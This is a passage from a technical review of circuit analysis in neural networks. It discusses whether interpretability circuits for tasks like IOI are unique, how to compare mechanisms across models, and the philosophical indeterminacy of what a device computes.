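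Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison doesn't fit every pair of circuits. In the six-node network, someone who takes v₁ to be the whole mechanism would expect ablating v₂ to have no effect, but the ablation changes the output.

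### When different circuits share a mechanism

Results from a copying task studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same steps. To measure how interchangeable the circuits for rare and common tokens were, they started with the edges common to all conditions and added those that the search had selected for only one frequency band. The added edges improved accuracy on that band, but they also improved it on other bands by 81% to 97% as much. If the edges did a computation specific to one band, they should have helped much less on the others.

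The researchers also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when a model has them. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which to use. One rule required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The other required it to ignore the earlier text and give a memorised answer. In six models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not memory, and removing MLPs did the reverse.

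| | Copying task, different frequency bands | Two-rule task, different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of specific edges elsewhere, relative to their benefit at home | 81% to 97% | about −6% |
| Overlap between circuits | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |

The method therefore distinguishes mechanisms that work on different prompts, but is less suited to comparing two mechanisms that each work on every prompt. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits would easily pass a transfer test even if they used different algorithms, because both always give the right answer.

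Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common tokens in the intact model. For all but the smallest model, the output followed the donor's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the swaps generally worked best in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer. They show that rare and common tokens produce compatible signals in those layers, but not that the model computed them in the same way.

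The researchers distinguish three explanations for finding different subgraphs: an unstable search, several subgraphs that work equally well, and several independent pathways in the model. They say their evidence directly supports only the first two. The distinction also applies to the 20 IOI circuits, because finding different subgraphs does not by itself show that the model has different pathways.

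### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model.

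If s is the number of times the variant is closer in 2n comparisons, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the comparison then does not distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on models that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 models of each. All the models were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. Internal activations can therefore be used to distinguish algorithms even when their accuracy is similar.

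On IOI, the scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models.

Nobody has yet used the score to compare two subgraphs of one model, such as Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits. The score also relies on a known circuit, since the experimenter has to decide which components can change without changing the algorithm, and researchers generally decide this by ablation. Sun and Toneva add that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. Two sorting procedures may be the same when described only as "sort, then check" but different when the description includes each comparison.

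### Circuits that serve several tasks

The assumption of one circuit per task also fails when one circuit serves many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five language models. The researchers ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to that task and to the others. With one search method, EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, for circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

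Neuron circuits are more specific, but they vary more from prompt to prompt. Components that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits typically made up 88.6% of each circuit at the coarser level and 3.9% at the neuron level. Researchers may therefore find that a circuit covering a whole task contains components that most tasks use, and that a more specific one contains neurons that matter for only a few prompts.

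The search method can affect the circuit more than the task does. At the coarser level, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another method, RelP, overlapped by only 0.23. Much of the overlap between tasks probably comes from MLPs, which make up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Two tasks can share a component without sharing an algorithm, because one MLP can do different things for each.

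A comparison between circuits can depend on how a program breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in each model had an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken the ties by the heads' order in the network. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.028, so most of the apparent agreement had come from that ordering.

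Sheng and Fu also found components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Ablating these components in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. Circuits can therefore isolate something specific to a task, but how much they isolate depends on the components and the comparison.

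### The cost of showing that a circuit is the only one

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. If α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, the average number of interventions is at least

log(1/α) / D*

D* measures how much information each intervention provides for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, the two mechanisms respond identically to every permitted experiment, so no amount of data from those experiments can distinguish them.

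Suppose the claim is that a particular set of attention heads passes a test more than 90% of the time, with an accepted risk of 5%. The formula gives a minimum of about 180 interventions if the true success rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Circuits that barely pass need many more interventions to certify because the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold.

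He and colleagues applied this to IOI by replacing the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with their outputs on a donor prompt. The set passed if the model preferred the donor's answer in more than 90% of cases. No single head or pair of heads passed in GPT-2 small, but some sets of three did. They also tested five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, and found that exactly one pair passed in each.

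A fixed intervention can therefore leave one smallest circuit, at least when the components are whole heads. These pairs do not fully explain IOI, because they carry the answer at the end of the prompt, and most of the computation that finds it may have happened earlier. The result also depends on the threshold, since some of the five models needed three heads at 95%.

He and colleagues then tested seven larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that a small set of heads is enough takes relatively few interventions, because one example proves it. Showing that no smaller set works takes more, because the experimenter has to rule out every one. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

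A claim that a circuit is unique is also a claim about every alternative circuit, and there are far too many sets of edges to test one by one. Chen and colleagues needed only a second accurate circuit to refute uniqueness for IOI under their test. Establishing uniqueness under a stricter test would require a proof that rules out most alternatives at once.

### Which function a device computes

Even if only one circuit passed, people might disagree about what it computes. Philosophers of computation have discussed this problem for physical devices in general. Oron Shagrir describes a device with two inputs and one output, each a voltage between 0 and 10:

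| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| both below 2.5 volts | below 2.5 volts |
| both above 5 volts | above 5 volts |
| any other combination | between 2.5 and 5 volts |

The same electrical device can compute AND if we count voltages above 5 volts as 1 and the rest as 0, or OR if we lower the threshold to 2.5 volts. The physical facts about the device fit both interpretations. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argue that a system's dynamics usually do not determine which function it computes.

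The same thing happens in a neuron that adds two bits, a and b, so that its activity h is 0, 1 or 2. If only 2 counts as "on", the neuron computes AND. If both 1 and 2 count, it computes OR. This is one way a circuit in Méloux and colleagues' experiment could have several interpretations.

One reply is that the device's wider causal role determines what it computes. Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, holds that what a mechanism computes can depend on how it interacts with the system around it. If the voltage controls a lock that opens only above 5 volts, we have good reason to describe the device as an AND gate. Shagrir instead appeals to what the device's states represent.

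In a neural network, the wider role includes what later components do with a signal. Suppose the adding neuron feeds one component that outputs max(0, h − 1) and another that outputs min(1, h). The first responds only when both bits are 1, so it uses the neuron as an AND gate. The second responds when either bit is 1, so it uses the neuron as an OR gate. Subtracting the first output from the second gives XOR:

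min(1, h) − max(0, h − 1) = 0, 1, 0 for h = 0, 1, 2

In the whole network, the neuron serves both purposes, so neither interpretation alone describes its role. A circuit that includes only one of the later components will favour one interpretation. Interpreting a signal by its wider causal role is therefore difficult in a circuit test, because the test ablates the complement, which may contain some of the components that determine what the signal is used for. To find out what a part of the circuit does for the model, a researcher may have to look at the intact model as well.

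A language model's final output is less ambiguous, because each logit belongs to a particular token and the software prints the selected token. Reading a high score for "Mary" as a low one would misdescribe how people use the model. But the IOI task can still be described in several ways. A circuit that answers "Mary" could be finding the name that occurs once, avoiding the name that occurs twice, or identifying who receives the flowers. These rules all give the same answer on standard IOI prompts.

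New prompts can distinguish between such rules. For example, if a prompt says that John and Mary went to the store and mentions Mary again before John gives flowers to someone, both names occur twice, so a rule that looks for a name occurring once gives no answer. No new prompt would distinguish between the AND and OR interpretations of Shagrir's device, since they describe the same voltages in every case. The task a circuit performs can therefore be unclear either because the prompts are too limited or because the same behaviour has several correct descriptions.

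### Separating ablation, circuit and description

In the six-node network, we can vary the ablation, the circuit and the description one at a time. Suppose ablation sets nodes to 1 instead of 0. The circuit v₁ now fails, because the five ablated nodes contribute an odd number of ones, which reverses the output. The circuit made up of v₂ and v₄ still passes, because the four ones from the ablated nodes cancel out. Of the 16 circuits that were faithful under zero ablation, eight remain faithful.

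The same 16 circuits pass whether the replacement values are zeros or all come from one other input, because the nodes outside any of these circuits always combine to give 0. A researcher who settled on either ablation would still have to choose between v₁ and the pair v₂, v₄.

We can keep zero ablation and the circuit v₂, v₄ but swap the names of the two signal values, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. Then v₄, which output 1 when the inputs differed under the old names, outputs 1 when they match. The signals and all the test results stay the same.

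A clear question about what the circuit has to compute can rule out some ablations, and the way later components use a signal can favour one description over another. Comparing more of the circuit's behaviour with the intact model's can rule out some circuits, as it did with Edge Pruning. But v₁ and the pair v₂, v₄ both match this network's output exactly on every input, so choosing between them requires a further preference, such as for fewer nodes.
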